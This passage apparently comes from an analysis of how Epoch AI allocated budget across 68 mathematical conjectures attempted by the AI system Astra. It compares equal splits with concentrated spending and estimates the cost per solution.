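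An equal split is sensible for a benchmark because it makes the systems easy to compare. For someone who just wants solutions, it is the best plan only if the problems are equally valuable and look equally promising, and each extra dollar spent on a problem adds less to the chance of success than the one before. It also helps if the problems have little in common. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. One new insight might conceivably settle all seven, but when each problem is attempted separately, an insight from one attempt can't be used in the others.

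The third condition clearly fails for small budgets. Suppose Epoch had divided each $300 into shorter, independent attempts. Treating the recorded costs as typical, the results for the two easiest problems would be:

| Use of $300 | Chance of solving 74 | Chance of solving 126 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of $300 | 100% | 100% |
| Two attempts of $150 | 75% | 0% |
| Three attempts of $100 | 70% | 0% |

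Someone who stops at $150 won't find a proof that takes $154 of work, so it might have been better to attempt fewer problems and spend more on each. Even if all the problems look alike, attempting half as many with twice the budget for each will solve more on average if doubling the budget more than doubles the chance of solving each one.

A pricing error provides a rough test of whether fewer, larger attempts would have worked better. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of a cheaper model, and the failed attempts actually cost about $560 each. With this larger budget, Astra also disproved conjecture 1, for $405, a result Epoch didn't count. The equal split had a nominal total of $20,400, which would pay for about 36 attempts at $560. If Astra solved three in 68 at that limit, a random 36 would yield 1.6 solutions on average, compared with two from the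 equal split. So spending more on fewer conjectures chosen at random would probably not have helped, though three solutions are very little evidence. The software also overstated Astra's remaining budget, which may have affected how Astra paced its work.

Concentrating the money can solve more conjectures than splitting it equally if there is some sign of which problems are going well. Suppose Epoch had spent $150 on each conjecture, had a reviewer drop half of them, and then spent another $300 on each of the remaining 34. The total would again be $20,400. Going by the recorded costs, this plan would solve about 2.6 conjectures on average if the reviewer always kept the five that Astra has solved, but only 1.5 if the reviewer chose at random. It beats the equal split if each of the five has at least a 72% chance of being kept. Nobody knows whether a reviewer could choose this well, since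 a promising partial proof may still fail at the last step.

Additional spending produced far fewer solutions per dollar. The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the three additional ones about $67,000 each, bringing the total cost of all attempts to over $220,000. The 172 complete attempts on another 56 conjectures all failed.

Three failures on a conjecture are a reason to move on, but how strong a reason depends on how likely Astra seemed to be able to solve it at the start. Suppose that chance was 10%, and that if Astra can solve the conjecture, each attempt succeeds one time in three, as with problems 548 and 571. After three failures, the chance that Astra can solve it falls to about 3%, and the next attempt has about a 1% chance of success. At $1,000 an attempt, that works out to an average of almost $100,000 per solution. If the starting chance had been 50%, the next attempt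 would still have almost an 8% chance of success, and the average would be about $13,000 per solution.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released. So at least some of the conjectures that Astra had failed to solve could be solved with another method or a larger budget. Epoch doesn't list what those solutions cost, so we can't conclude from them that Astra should have been given more time.
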